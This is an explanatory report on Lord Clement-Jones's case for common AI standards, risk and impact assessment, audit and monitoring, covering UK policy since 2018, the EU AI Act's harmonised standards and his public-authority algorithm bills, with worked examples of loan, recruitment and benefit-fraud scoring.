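# Lord Clement-Jones on AI standards, assurance and risk assessment

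## Who is Lord Clement-Jones, and what are the tools he wants regulators to use?

Lord (Tim) Clement-Jones is a Liberal Democrat member of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, where he speaks for his party on digital policy. He chaired the Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in 2017–18 and has argued about how to regulate AI ever since. He accepts that countries will write different AI laws, but his central proposal is that they agree on common standards for assessing an AI system's risks and for testing, auditing and monitoring it. Developers could then sell across borders, and customers would have better grounds for trusting what they buy.

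He co-founded and co-chairs the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal forum of MPs and peers. According to the biography in the Foundation for Science and Technology's *AI Strategy*, he was also a founding member of the parliamentary group on AI at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, and a consultant to the Council of Europe's committee on AI. In 2024 he published a short book, *Living with the Algorithm*. In *Book Review*, the technology lawyer Chng (2025) highlights his complaint that a focus on "innovation-friendly" regulation can mislead regulators, who should concentrate on assessing risk and putting guardrails around high-impact uses.

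He also has a commercial interest in the subject. He is a consultant to DLA Piper, a multinational law firm. In a Lords debate in June 2026, he declared that he advises the firm "on AI policy and regulation", according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), a web copy of the official record. Large law firms sell advice on complying with the kind of rules he wants, so the interest is directly relevant to his argument.

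### One bank and its loan-scoring system

According to Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024), the official record of a debate that March, Lord Holmes of Richmond asked his colleagues to imagine an AI system turning them down for a loan, perhaps without their knowing that AI was involved. The example from Holmes, a Conservative peer who served on the 2018 committee, helps explain terms that people in this field often use loosely.

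Suppose a bank buys a scoring system from a software company. The system calculates a score from an applicant's income, debts and payment history, and the bank refuses anyone who scores below a cut-off.

Before signing the contract, the bank's risk team does a risk assessment, listing what could go wrong and judging how likely and how serious each failure would be. The scores might be too generous, which would lose the bank money, or too harsh on people with irregular incomes. A model fitted to years of low interest rates might also misjudge borrowers once rates rise.

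An algorithmic impact assessment is a form of risk assessment centred on the people affected, here the applicants. The bank documents whom the scores will affect, whether those people will know that software scored them, and how they can get a human to review the decision. It usually does this before using the system on real customers. The focus on applicants matters because an error can harm them without hurting the bank much. If the system wrongly refuses one in five good borrowers from a small minority, the bank loses little business, but the harm to that minority is large.

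Both documents contain predictions, and the bank can test them. Suppose it runs the system on the records of past borrowers who repaid in full, and finds that the system would have approved 90% of the men and 82% of the women. Nobody can say whether that eight-point gap is acceptable without criteria, and a technical standard can supply some. This is a document, agreed in a standards body, that sets out requirements or guidance for a product, process or organisation. It might specify how to measure the gap, which records to use and what to write down. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. It may also leave the bank or its regulator to decide how large a gap is tolerable, so two banks following the same standard could compare their results and still disagree about what to do with them.

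Some months after launch, the bank's own staff or outsiders carry out an audit, a structured check of the system or the bank against set criteria. Between audits, the bank monitors approvals and defaults each month, because its applicants and the economy will gradually become different from those reflected in the records it used for the original test.

If the bank wants evidence to show others, it can seek certification, which is a written statement by an independent body that a product, person or organisation meets a standard. If the certificate covers the bank's procedures for managing AI, an applicant can learn from it that the bank reviews its models and keeps records, but not whether her own refusal was fair. Certifying and testing bodies can themselves be accredited, which means they are officially recognised as competent to do their work. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation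 Service accredits a certifier after examining its staff and methods, but does not assess the bank.

AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, meets stated criteria. In December 2021 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body, published a plan for building a British market in these services. One of the plan's six priorities was to develop standards that would give the industry a common language (Research Live, 2021). Without one, a bank's auditor and a hospital's auditor could use "fair" to mean different things.

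The bank doesn't have to use any of these tools unless a regulator makes them mandatory, for instance by requiring an impact assessment before launch or by naming the standard that an auditor must apply. Clement-Jones's view of how much should be mandatory has changed a good deal since 2018.

### From a voluntary code to binding standards

*AI in the UK* (2018), the report of the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which Lord Clement-Jones chaired, describes three views on regulation among the committee's witnesses. Some thought existing law was sufficient. techUK, a trade body for more than 950 companies, pointed to data protection law, and the Law Society of England and Wales advised waiting until the technology had matured. Others wanted to regulate cautiously and in stages because they feared stifling innovation. A third group, including the Foundation for Responsible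 Robotics, wanted immediate action to stop algorithms perpetuating injustice.

The committee wrote that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate" and that existing regulators were best placed to judge the effects on their own sectors. It recommended that a new Office for AI work with the CDEI to look for gaps in the law. Ministers quoted that paragraph and agreed with it in the UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018). AI Business interviewed Clement-Jones on publication day and used his view of a new regulator as the headline, *We Don't Think A Special AI Regulator Is The Way Forward*.

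In the meantime, the committee wanted mostly voluntary measures. It proposed a cross-sector ethical code that companies could sign up to. It asked industry to devise its own way of telling consumers when AI was making significant decisions about them, while noting that AdChoices, the advertising industry's comparable scheme for targeted adverts, had been "largely ineffective". It also called for new approaches to auditing the datasets that developers use. Standards had a modest role. Expert bodies including the British Standards Institution would help write guidance on making AI systems intelligible, and developers would agree standards for their own sectors.

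The committee was much stricter about explanations. It held that nobody should deploy a system with a substantial effect on a person's life unless the system could generate a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, even if that meant delay. A bank whose scoring software could not explain a refusal would have had trouble meeting this standard. The committee also said that the code might in time become the basis for statutory rules, and it described the plans for the CDEI as a possible blueprint for a regulator, should Britain ever need one.

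In December 2020 the Lords Liaison Committee published a follow-up, *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*, with help from members of the original committee. The Liaison Committee argued that people now broadly agreed on the ethics and that the task was to put them into practice. It therefore recommended that the CDEI publish "national standards for the ethical development and deployment of AI". According to UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020), these would be two frameworks, one for developing AI, covering issues such as prejudice and bias, and the other for its use by policymakers and businesses. In the loan case, the software company would consult the development framework and the bank would consult the one on use.

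In the same report, Clement-Jones and his colleagues judged that the challenges of AI "cannot currently be tackled by cross-cutting regulation" and that sector regulators were better placed to find the gaps. They wanted common standards but still did not favour a general AI law. The government did not commit to either standards or a law. In the UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), ministers pointed to existing guidance for the public sector and said they were still considering what the CDEI should do.

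Clement-Jones had changed his position by May 2022, when he opened a Lords debate on the follow-up report. According to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 25th May 2022* (2022), he thought that "some horizontality" across government, business and society was necessary, especially for accountability and transparency. He also wanted standards of risk and impact assessment, audit and monitoring "to be enshrined in regulation". One practical reason was that the EU was drafting its AI Act, a law whose duties grow with the risk a system poses, and the Act would apply to British companies that sold into Europe. When he described the 2020 report, he emphasised its national standards and left out its rejection of cross-cutting regulation. He was entitled to change his mind, and the technology had moved quickly, but the demand for binding standards was his own and not a finding of either report.

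### British policy since 2021

Clement-Jones liked the government's National AI Strategy of September 2021, a ten-year plan that included a commitment to international standards and led to the AI Standards Hub, a partnership that helps people find and shape standards. He disliked the white paper, a formal statement of policy, that the Conservative government published in March 2023. It proposed that existing regulators should oversee AI within their own remits. *AI regulation in the UK*, an overview by the law firm Bird & Bird, contrasts this with creating a new regulator. The white paper set out five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, and asked regulators to apply them without giving them new powers.

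Clement-Jones set out his alternative in the March 2024 debate on Lord Holmes's bill to create a central AI authority. He asked for risk-based regulation across sectors and specific rules for sectors such as finance, both "underpinned by common trustworthy standards of risk assessment, audit and monitoring". The rules would bind adopters of AI as well as developers. He credited the approach to an interim report by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee.

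Under that scheme, the bank and its software supplier would both have duties. The financial regulator could add requirements about lending, and the methods of assessment and audit would be shared with other industries. The argument for a cross-sector layer is stronger outside banking, because an employer who uses similar software to sift job applications has no equivalent of the financial regulator. According to Hansard, Clement-Jones told the Lords that no effective regulator covers the workplace. If each regulator applies the principles only within its own remit, a rejected job applicant may not be covered by any of them.

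Viscount Camrose, the minister who replied, argued that legislating too soon could produce measures that were ineffective, disproportionate or quickly out of date. But he conceded that the government expected to place a statutory duty on regulators to have regard to the principles after a trial period, and that it believed every country would eventually need legislation once the risks of the most capable systems were better understood. The two sides therefore disagreed more about timing and whether to have a central authority than about whether to legislate at all.

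Labour took office in July 2024 promising binding regulation for the companies developing the most powerful models. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records a Labour minister telling the Lords a year later that existing regulators should handle most AI systems, though work on a consultation about legislation continued. In January 2026, ministers wrote to 19 regulators, asking each for a plan to enable safe innovation with AI. The King's Speech that May, which set out the government's bills for the new session, contained no general AI bill, but it did include a bill on regulation and growth, with powers to let companies test new products in supervised "sandboxes".

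In the debate of June 2026, Clement-Jones called this "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation" and asked why the government would not bring forward a cross-sector framework. The complaint conflates such a framework with Labour's promise, which was to bind the makers of the most powerful models. A bank scoring loan applicants would have fallen outside that promise even if ministers had kept it. His argument from public opinion was stronger. He cited a finding by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, that 89% of the public support an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. Eight years earlier, he had thought such a regulator was the wrong approach.

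Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, defended regulation "at the point of use". She argued that AI has too many applications for a single approach, and that sector regulators know their own markets, risks and consumers. Parallel Parliament records her adding that data protection law and the Online Safety Act already apply to AI in some cases. In mid-2026, a bank using AI to score loans was subject to data protection law and its financial regulators, but not to any general AI statute. The legislative programme announced in May contained no general AI bill, so the government inherited none when it changed again later in the year.

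## How would common standards help British AI firms work under the EU AI Act?

A British company that sells AI in the EU must obey the AI Act, even if the UK has no general AI law of its own. Lord Clement-Jones based his argument for common standards on this fact and developed it in four statements between April 2023 and March 2024.

The earliest was PoliticsHome's *The long-awaited AI Governance White Paper falls far short*, an article responding to the white paper. He wrote that British developers with international ambitions would have to comply with the EU's rules whatever ministers decided at home, and that to avoid liability in the United States they would also have to adopt the AI risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The framework is voluntary guidance on identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems,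 and NIST doesn't certify anyone for following it. Clement-Jones explained his reasoning that July in CXOTalk's interview *Responsible AI, Public Policy, and Social Impact* (2023). Americans set norms through litigation, he argued, so a claimant could cite a developer's departure from NIST's framework as useful evidence in court, though following the framework wouldn't guarantee that the developer won.

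A company that faces several sets of rules saves money if the same tests and documents count towards all of them. Clement-Jones called in the Lords that month for the standards he proposed to converge internationally and be interoperable, according to Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate*. Rules are interoperable when evidence of compliance produced for one jurisdiction also counts in another, even though their laws differ. In March 2024 he added that common standards would help business "irrespective of the level of obligation to adopt them in different jurisdictions", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] Debate*. On this view, an exporter would benefit from a common standard even if it were voluntary in Britain but carried legal weight in the EU.

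Lord Clement-Jones expected buyers to do much of the enforcing. He told CXOTalk that businesses and governments would refuse "black box" systems, whose reasoning nobody can inspect, and that a consumer product without a certificate or a Kitemark, the British Standards Institution's quality mark, would not sell. He also thought it would be "crazy" for a country of no more than 70 million people to write completely different rules from the EU's, since an American company could then set up in Paris or Berlin and reach a bigger market.

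The argument supports common standards better than it supports a British AI law. Exporters to the EU already have to follow its rules, so a British law that copied them would open no new market to those firms and would impose new costs on companies that sell only at home. Clement-Jones needs his other argument, about public trust and protection from harm, to justify applying the law to those domestic companies. He had little opposition on interoperability itself. According to Parallel Parliament, a minister told the Lords in October 2023 that it was essential.

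He was less precise about which standards he meant. He mentioned the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), NIST and the engineers' association IEEE, and said that their standards were "all coming together", but he did not name a numbered ISO/IEC standard in any of the four statements. Lord Lansley, a Conservative, named one in April 2025, when he asked whether the government would use its product safety bill to introduce requirements based on ISO/IEC 42001. Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025) records the science minister, Lord Vallance, replying that this would be part of the work on assurance tools. Vallance called standards "critical" but did not promise a requirement.

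### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an obvious candidate for a common standard because organisations anywhere can use it. It covers an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines it uses to run its AI work. The organisation must assess risks and impacts, audit itself and correct any problems it finds, and a certifier checks that it does so.

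CMS, an international law firm, advises that a certificate can set a company apart in tenders and when customers vet it before signing a contract. This supports Clement-Jones's expectation about buyers. But CMS warns that the standard covers processes and doesn't guarantee the quality of a system's outputs, that certification reflects only the time of the assessment, and that the cost may outweigh the benefit for a company that uses little AI.

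The AI Act's main requirements concern the AI system itself. Suppose a company in Leeds makes software that ranks job applicants and wants to sell it to a German retailer. The Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses, so the company, as the system's provider, must meet detailed duties. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would help with some of them.

| What the AI Act requires | What the certificate contributes |
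|---|---|
| Managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life (Article 9) | A working risk process, which the company may have to redirect from its own business risks to the applicants' rights |
| Relevant and sufficiently representative training and test data (Article 10) | Procedures for handling data, but no proof that the data suit German applicants |
| Technical documentation, automatic logs and instructions for the customer (Articles 11–13) | Some reusable records, though the Act prescribes much of the content |
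| A design that lets people oversee and override the system (Article 14) | Little, because this depends on the product |
| Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Procedures for testing, but no assurance about the results |
| A quality management system (Article 17) | A large overlap, but no legal presumption of compliance |

The company must then complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration that the system complies, attach the CE marking, register the system in an EU database and appoint a representative in the EU. It doesn't need an outside assessor. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, confirms that among the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, currently come under outside assessors, which the Act calls notified bodies.

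Clement-Jones was therefore half right about marks. Once the high-risk rules apply, the Leeds company can't lawfully sell its software in the EU without a CE marking, but it awards that marking to itself. If the German retailer wants an independent opinion, it has to ask for one, and may well ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate would help the company win the contract, but it wouldn't establish that the product was legal.

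### How a European standard gets legal force

Article 40 of the Act provides a more direct route by giving legal weight to harmonised standards, which are European standards made at the European Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal. In May 2023 the Commission requested a set covering high-risk systems from CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Experts on their joint AI committee, JTC 21, write the drafts, and the national bodies comment and vote on them.

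After a standard is published, the Commission checks it against the Act and cites it if it accurately reflects the law, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Authorities must then presume that a system or company that conforms to the standard also complies with the Act. This presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, a limit the Commission repeated in a draft of its revised request. An authority can also rebut the presumption with evidence. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then work out its own way to prove compliance.

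By late October 2026 only one AI standard had completed the process. EN 18286 sets requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems, and it applies in every sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July and its citation to 14 October. The British edition was on sale before the citation, and on 23 July the British Standards Institution (BSI) advertised it as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act" in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026). This claim was nearly three months premature. It was also too broad, because the presumption covers only quality management under Article 17. If the Leeds company follows EN 18286, it will be presumed to meet the requirement in the last row of the table,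 but it will still have to prove that it meets the others.

The other standards are very late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, describes all of them as still in development. CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025. The briefing gives the revised deadline as August 2025, while a presentation from the Council of the EU gives August 2026, but most of the standards missed both dates. In October 2025 the two organisations decided to have a small group of experts finish the six most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

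Smith, a specialist in AI standards, attributes the slow pace partly to the size and diversity of JTC 21, whose members have to reach consensus. He also notes that the EU wants standards on some matters that have no international standard or even an established technical method, so the committee has no good industry practice to copy.

The EU finished its AI law before the standards were ready, then postponed parts of it. The amending regulation gives the late standards as one reason for moving the duties on recruitment software and other listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. The delay is awkward for Clement-Jones, who had told CXOTalk that countries could move to common standards "fairly quickly", even if they couldn't agree on how much to regulate.

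The new dates also give companies a reason to export early. If the Leeds company lawfully sells its first copy in the EU before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk duties. The exemption ends when the company significantly changes the design, so it may not last long for a company that updates its software often. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

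### Britain's part in the drafting, and the AI Standards Hub

Britain still helps to write these standards, because CEN and CENELEC admit national bodies from outside the EU. According to a BSI presentation, Britain leads important parts of the work on AI, including ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. Britain also takes an active part in the international committee behind the ISO/IEC standards, which has 37 participating countries by the presentation's count. British employers and developers can therefore raise concerns about both the European and the international drafts through BSI.

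However, the Commission decides which standards to request and which to cite, and Britain has no vote on either decision. Clement-Jones regrets this, and told CXOTalk that he would much prefer regulation "on the basis of 28 rather than 27".

In his March 2024 speech, Lord Clement-Jones saw an opportunity for Britain in BSI and the AI Standards Hub, and mentioned that an OECD expert group was looking for common ground between the various standards. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, leads the Hub in partnership with BSI and the National Physical Laboratory, which specialises in measurement. The Hub began in October 2022 with a six-month pilot and about £1.3 million of government seed funding. It runs a searchable database of standards, training courses, discussion forums and events, and tells users when they can comment on draft standards.

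Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco (2023), in *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023*, judged the Hub's pilot "widely successful" in a review for the government. By the end of the pilot, the Hub's database held 346 standards and 869 people had opened accounts. About 67% of survey respondents agreed that the Hub was already helping Britain to have an internationally recognised voice on AI standards. But only 29 people answered the survey, about 3% of account holders, and Taylor and colleagues warned that less engaged users were less likely to reply. They also drew on 16 interviews, and found that participants knew little about what the Hub had achieved abroad.

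The figures are reasonable evidence that the Hub found an audience. They don't show that it changed the text of any standard, and Clement-Jones's hopes for British influence depend on such changes. During the pilot, the Hub recommended that its users comment on four drafts, and its links to drafts on BSI's website received 793 clicks. Six months is also too short to judge the Hub's influence, given how long JTC 21 has taken.

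The AI Standards Hub was still active in 2026. It says its 2025 summit, organised with the OECD, the UN human rights office and the non-profit Partnership on AI, included sessions on how standards could make different countries' rules interoperable. IAPP's *The interplay between AI standards, regulations* reports on another summit in 2026, where participants said that companies may be concentrating on standards and assurance while the rules are still developing.

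Its future is less certain. Taylor and colleagues' first recommendation was to plan for long-term finance. More recently, UKRI, the public body that funds British research, reported in *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* that a review had called for significant change at the Turing. UKRI wants the institute to serve national resilience, security and defence, and asked for a plan by September 2026. Helping a small recruitment company understand European standards is not an obvious part of that mission, so another partner might have to take on more of the work.

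### Who writes the standards, and what they can decide

Standards committees need experts who can attend meetings for years, and large companies find it easiest to pay for them. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI standards process faces probe* (2025) reports that Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about the AI standards in 2025. According to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*, the group objected that CEN and CENELEC don't have to publish the names of the people involved or the minutes of their meetings, and that the Commission had not ensured a balanced mix of interests. This is a serious problem for Clement-Jones if he wants standards to earn public trust, because people can't easily trust rules when they don't know who wrote them.

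The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed their work substantively, and was trying to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged it to press for more open procedures and made a series of suggestions. Her inquiry examined the Commission's conduct, so her finding doesn't establish that the committees were balanced.

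Defenders can also point to ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits it with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. One consumer organisation can't match the technology industry's resources, but its involvement and the Commission's review together make it hard to argue that industry simply captured the process. Publishing names and minutes would address much of the remaining criticism.

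Value judgements are harder for standards to settle. Suppose the Leeds company's software shortlists 30% of the men who apply and 25% of the women. The women's rate is 83% of the men's, which passes the four-fifths rule of thumb that American regulators adopted in 1978. British and EU discrimination law sets no fixed ratio, and a court might ask the employer to justify the difference. Engineers have no special authority to decide how large a gap is fair.

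As with the bank's loan scores, a standard can specify how to measure the gap and leave the judgement to legislators, regulators and courts. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) similarly describes standards as the processes and technical tools organisations use to put regulation into practice. The most defensible version of Clement-Jones's proposal also separates measurement from judgement. The company runs one test and writes one report, and the authorities in London and Berlin can reach different conclusions from it.

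Even this modest version works only if the standards require the same tests, and so far the European and international texts differ. Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission's AI Office signalled in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not completely match the Act as passed. The standard is therefore outside the EU's harmonised set. JTC 21 aims to align with and adopt international standards, as BSI's presentation notes, so the gap may narrow as it publishes more of its work. But convergence was still an aspiration when techUK (2025) reported on the first International AI Standards Summit that December. Clement-Jones's 2023 prediction that standards in Europe and America would end up "virtually identical" had not come true by late 2026.

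The savings are still real, though smaller than he suggested. The Leeds company can build one management system around EN 18286, reuse much of it for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and show American customers how its procedures match NIST's framework. It can use the same test results and risk records in all three markets. But it must still prepare a separate file for the EU, where neither the ISO certificate nor NIST's framework gives it a presumption of compliance.

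A British facial recognition company would save less, because it needs an assessment from a notified body designated under the Act until harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements and the company applies them in full. A British testing body could do that assessment only under an agreement between the UK and the EU. Common standards would make such an agreement easier to negotiate, but the UK and the EU would still have to sign it.

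## What would his proposals for compulsory impact assessment require?

Lord Clement-Jones wants organisations to assess an AI system's risks before they introduce it, and to take on further duties only if those risks are high. Speaking to CXOTalk in July 2023, he compared this assessment to the data protection impact assessment that organisations must already do before risky uses of personal data. If the system proved high-risk, they would have to be more open about it, do more to remove bias and explain decisions, and make clear who was liable for mistakes. Even a harmless system would need a short assessment to establish that it is harmless.

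One of his examples was live facial recognition, in which cameras scan a crowd for people on a watchlist. He considered it high-risk because it amounts to continuous surveillance. Before the police installed the cameras, he wanted an assessment of the impact on the public, how far people need to consent, and whether racial bias in the data affects whom the system picks out. His method suits this case well because the police know where the cameras will go and can measure error rates for different groups in advance. The King's Speech of May 2026 included legislation on facial recognition, according to *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Joe Jones, 2026).

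His other example was Llama, a language model that Meta had just released for anyone to download and adapt. Clement-Jones was nervous about what people might build with it and wanted Meta to publish a full impact assessment. That would be much harder to write, because Meta could test whether the model helps people do dangerous things but couldn't list every later use or the people affected. Meta also couldn't recall the copies if the assessment proved wrong. None of the proposals he has put to Parliament would have required Meta to write one. They mostly bind public authorities, which use AI to make decisions about particular people.

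### Five attempts to legislate

He introduced his first bill in November 2021, six months before he asked the Lords to have standards "enshrined in regulation". Under the bill, as described in UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithm Bill [HL]*, a public authority that bought or developed an automated decision-making system would have to complete an algorithmic impact assessment, and the government would gain a minister for standards in algorithm use. The bill had only a formal first reading before the session ended, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithm Bill [HL] 2021-22*.

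In February 2024 he tried to add a similar duty to the government's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*. This version was in some ways his toughest. It would have required a public authority to complete its assessment before using or procuring a system, and outsiders would have checked both the system and the assessment. The duty would also have applied to private companies when they performed public functions or used data that a public authority had collected. The bill and his amendment both fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election.

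He introduced the Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill that September, saying the country needed to avoid another Post Office scandal, Computer Weekly reported. In that scandal, courts convicted sub-postmasters on evidence from faulty accounting software. The Lords passed the bill on 7 February 2025, but it got no further than its first reading in the Commons, according to Westminster Brief's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*. The session ended on 29 April 2026, Parallel Parliament (2026) records. Unfinished bills lapse at the end of a session unless they have permission to continue, IBTimes UK explains, and private members' bills don't get it, so this one lapsed. Clement-Jones does not appear to have reintroduced it in the new session.

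While the bill was in the Lords, he also tabled amendments on the same issues to the government's Data (Use and Access) Bill, which became law in 2025 without a duty to carry out algorithmic impact assessments.

His fifth attempt concerned the workplace, where he had complained that no effective regulator covered AI. In 2025 he moved an amendment to the Employment Rights Bill to require assessments of the risks and impacts of AI at work. According to Parallel Parliament's *46 Lord Clement-Jones debates involving the Department for Business and Trade*, he wanted the government to commit immediately to dedicated AI legislation if it wouldn't accept the amendment. Lord Holmes supported him, but the Employment Rights Act became law that December without the requirement.

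### What a council would have to do under the 2024 bill

The September 2024 bill is the most detailed version of his proposals. His main evidence for it came from Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group. He told the Lords that councils' algorithms secretly gave fraud risk scores to about 540,000 people applying for housing benefit or help with council tax, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* (2024). He also cited the group's finding that a flawed algorithm at the Department for Work and Pensions had wrongly flagged 200,000 housing benefit claimants for possible fraud or error.

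Suppose an English council receives 10,000 applications for housing benefit a year, of which 200 are fraudulent. It wants to buy software to flag the 1,000 riskiest for an officer to investigate before the council pays. UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* covers any technology that "either assists or replaces" human judgement, so the council would still have duties under the bill if the officer made the final decision. The bill exempts national security systems and software that only automates a calculation people fully understand.

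Clause 3 would require the council to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before deploying the software. The council would have to describe the system in detail, weigh its benefits against its risks to applicants and staff, and explain how it had reduced those risks. It would also need independent outsiders to scrutinise the system's efficacy and accuracy, and a bias assessment to check that the system complied with the Equality Act and the Human Rights Act.

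If the outsiders find 120 real frauds among the 1,000 flagged applications, the software is six times better than picking applications at random, but it also subjects 880 honest people to an investigation. The bias assessment might show that it flags 18% of honest disabled applicants and 8% of other honest applicants. The council ought to know this before it signs anything, but at present it might rely on the supplier's sales brochure. Baroness Freeman of Steventon, who had managed online tools for predicting cancer outcomes, told the Lords that medical device rules had obliged her to provide evidence that the tools worked. She thought decisions about people's money were equally important.

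But the bill doesn't specify what should happen after a bad result. Nobody has to approve the assessment, and no finding automatically stops the council from using the software, although equality law might. The council would have to publish the assessment within 30 days of knowing the results, so it could start using the software before residents had read about its flaws.

Clause 4 would require a separate transparency record covering why the council wanted the software, its technical specifications, how it informs decisions and how humans oversee it. Under clause 5, the council would have to announce on a public register, by the day it started using the software, that an algorithm would help decide applications. It would also have to monitor the results, check that its data were accurate and up to date, and arrange regular audits. Ministers would set the rules for those audits later.

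The same clause would entitle each affected applicant to a personalised explanation. An applicant who learns that the software flagged her because two records gave different figures for her income could then correct the wrong one. A council might reasonably worry that detailed explanations would also teach fraudsters what to avoid. The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) has a procedure for sensitive information, but the bill contains no exemption for fraud detection, so ministers would have had to deal with the problem in regulations.

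Clause 6 would require the investigating officer to have the training and authority to challenge the software. Clause 7 would require automatic logs, normally kept for at least five years, showing whether each final decision followed the software's recommendation. If officers agreed with the software 998 times out of 1,000, the council would have reason to suspect that they were rubber-stamping its results.

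Clause 8 would forbid the council to use software that it couldn't properly assess or monitor, including when the supplier cited a contract or intellectual property to prevent this. The council should also require suppliers to disclose their own test results, including those for any foundation model in the product, such as Llama. The supplier would have to submit the system to the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, on request. This is the closest the bill comes to covering the makers of large models. It could be a strong provision, because a supplier that wanted public contracts would have to open its product to inspection.

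Finally, clause 9 would require the government to make sure applicants could challenge decisions and obtain redress through an independent dispute resolution service. Clement-Jones complained that the government's existing transparency scheme had no compliance mechanism, but his bill names no regulator and sets no penalties. If the council ignored its duty to publish an assessment, somebody would probably have to take it to court.

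### Where the bill departs from his own principles

Clause 7 is the only clause that refers to technical standards, and it does so in very general terms, requiring logs to be "in line with recognised standards or common specifications". The wording closely follows the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. The bill lets ministers decide the form of the impact assessment itself, although Clement-Jones's case for common standards is most relevant there.

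ISO/IEC 42005, a standard published in May 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect people and society. Like clause 3, it covers a description of the system, its benefits and harms, and measures to deal with them, but it goes into more detail about data, models and foreseeable misuse. The standard is voluntary, and it doesn't impose the bill's requirements for outside scrutiny, publication within 30 days or a check against British equality law. Ministers could sensibly base the form on the standard and add those requirements.

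The bill also largely omits the second half of his method, in which duties grow with the risk. A chatbot that helps officials decide which residents get a replacement bin would need the same basic assessment, register entry, logs and audits as the fraud score. Clause 3 does say the framework should introduce governance and auditing requirements that match the risks, so ministers could have created lighter and heavier versions, but Parliament would have had to trust them to do so.

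The start date is a more serious problem. Clause 2 applies the bill only to systems that an authority develops or procures at least six months after the bill becomes law. Many of the tools that Clement-Jones criticised were already in use, so the bill would not have covered them. A council could keep an old fraud-scoring system for years, and the new rules would apply only when it bought a replacement or, perhaps, signed a new contract. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the bill sets no final deadline for public authorities' existing systems. A simple amendment could have required an assessment of every existing system within, say, two years.

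### Would it create too much paperwork?

The Lords debated the bill on 13 December 2024. Viscount Camrose, by then speaking for the Conservative opposition, supported its aims but thought it too broad and prescriptive. He objected that it required a detailed assessment before an authority had bought a system.

Camrose's objection was mostly a misreading. Clause 3(1) requires the impact assessment before deployment, so the council could buy the software, test it and then complete the assessment. But clause 4(1) requires the transparency record "prior to use or procurement", and Camrose had a point about that record, because a council may not know a product's technical specifications or how its staff will use it until it has chosen a supplier. His objection would have been fully justified against the February 2024 amendment, which required the impact assessment before procurement.

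Camrose also said that the bill would require a new assessment for every update, although systems often change daily. But clause 3(3) requires the assessment to be updated when the system's "functionality, or the scope" changes, which wouldn't include an ordinary security patch. A trivial new feature might count, though, so his suggestion to limit the duty to significant changes was a good one.

The wording could also miss changes that matter. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, pointed out in the same debate that technology companies regularly replace their language models, and that a newer model can give quite different answers to the same question. If the council's supplier replaced the model inside the fraud software, the software might start flagging different people. It would still do the same job for the same applicants, so the supplier could argue that its functionality and scope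 had not changed. A better test would be whether the results have changed significantly.

Camrose suggested a definition that borrowed the 2023 white paper's focus on adaptive and autonomous systems. It would have excluded a fixed scorecard that adds ten points for a recent change of address, even though such a tool can treat people unfairly. The bill's broad definition makes more sense for benefit decisions, provided that the duties for simple tools are light.

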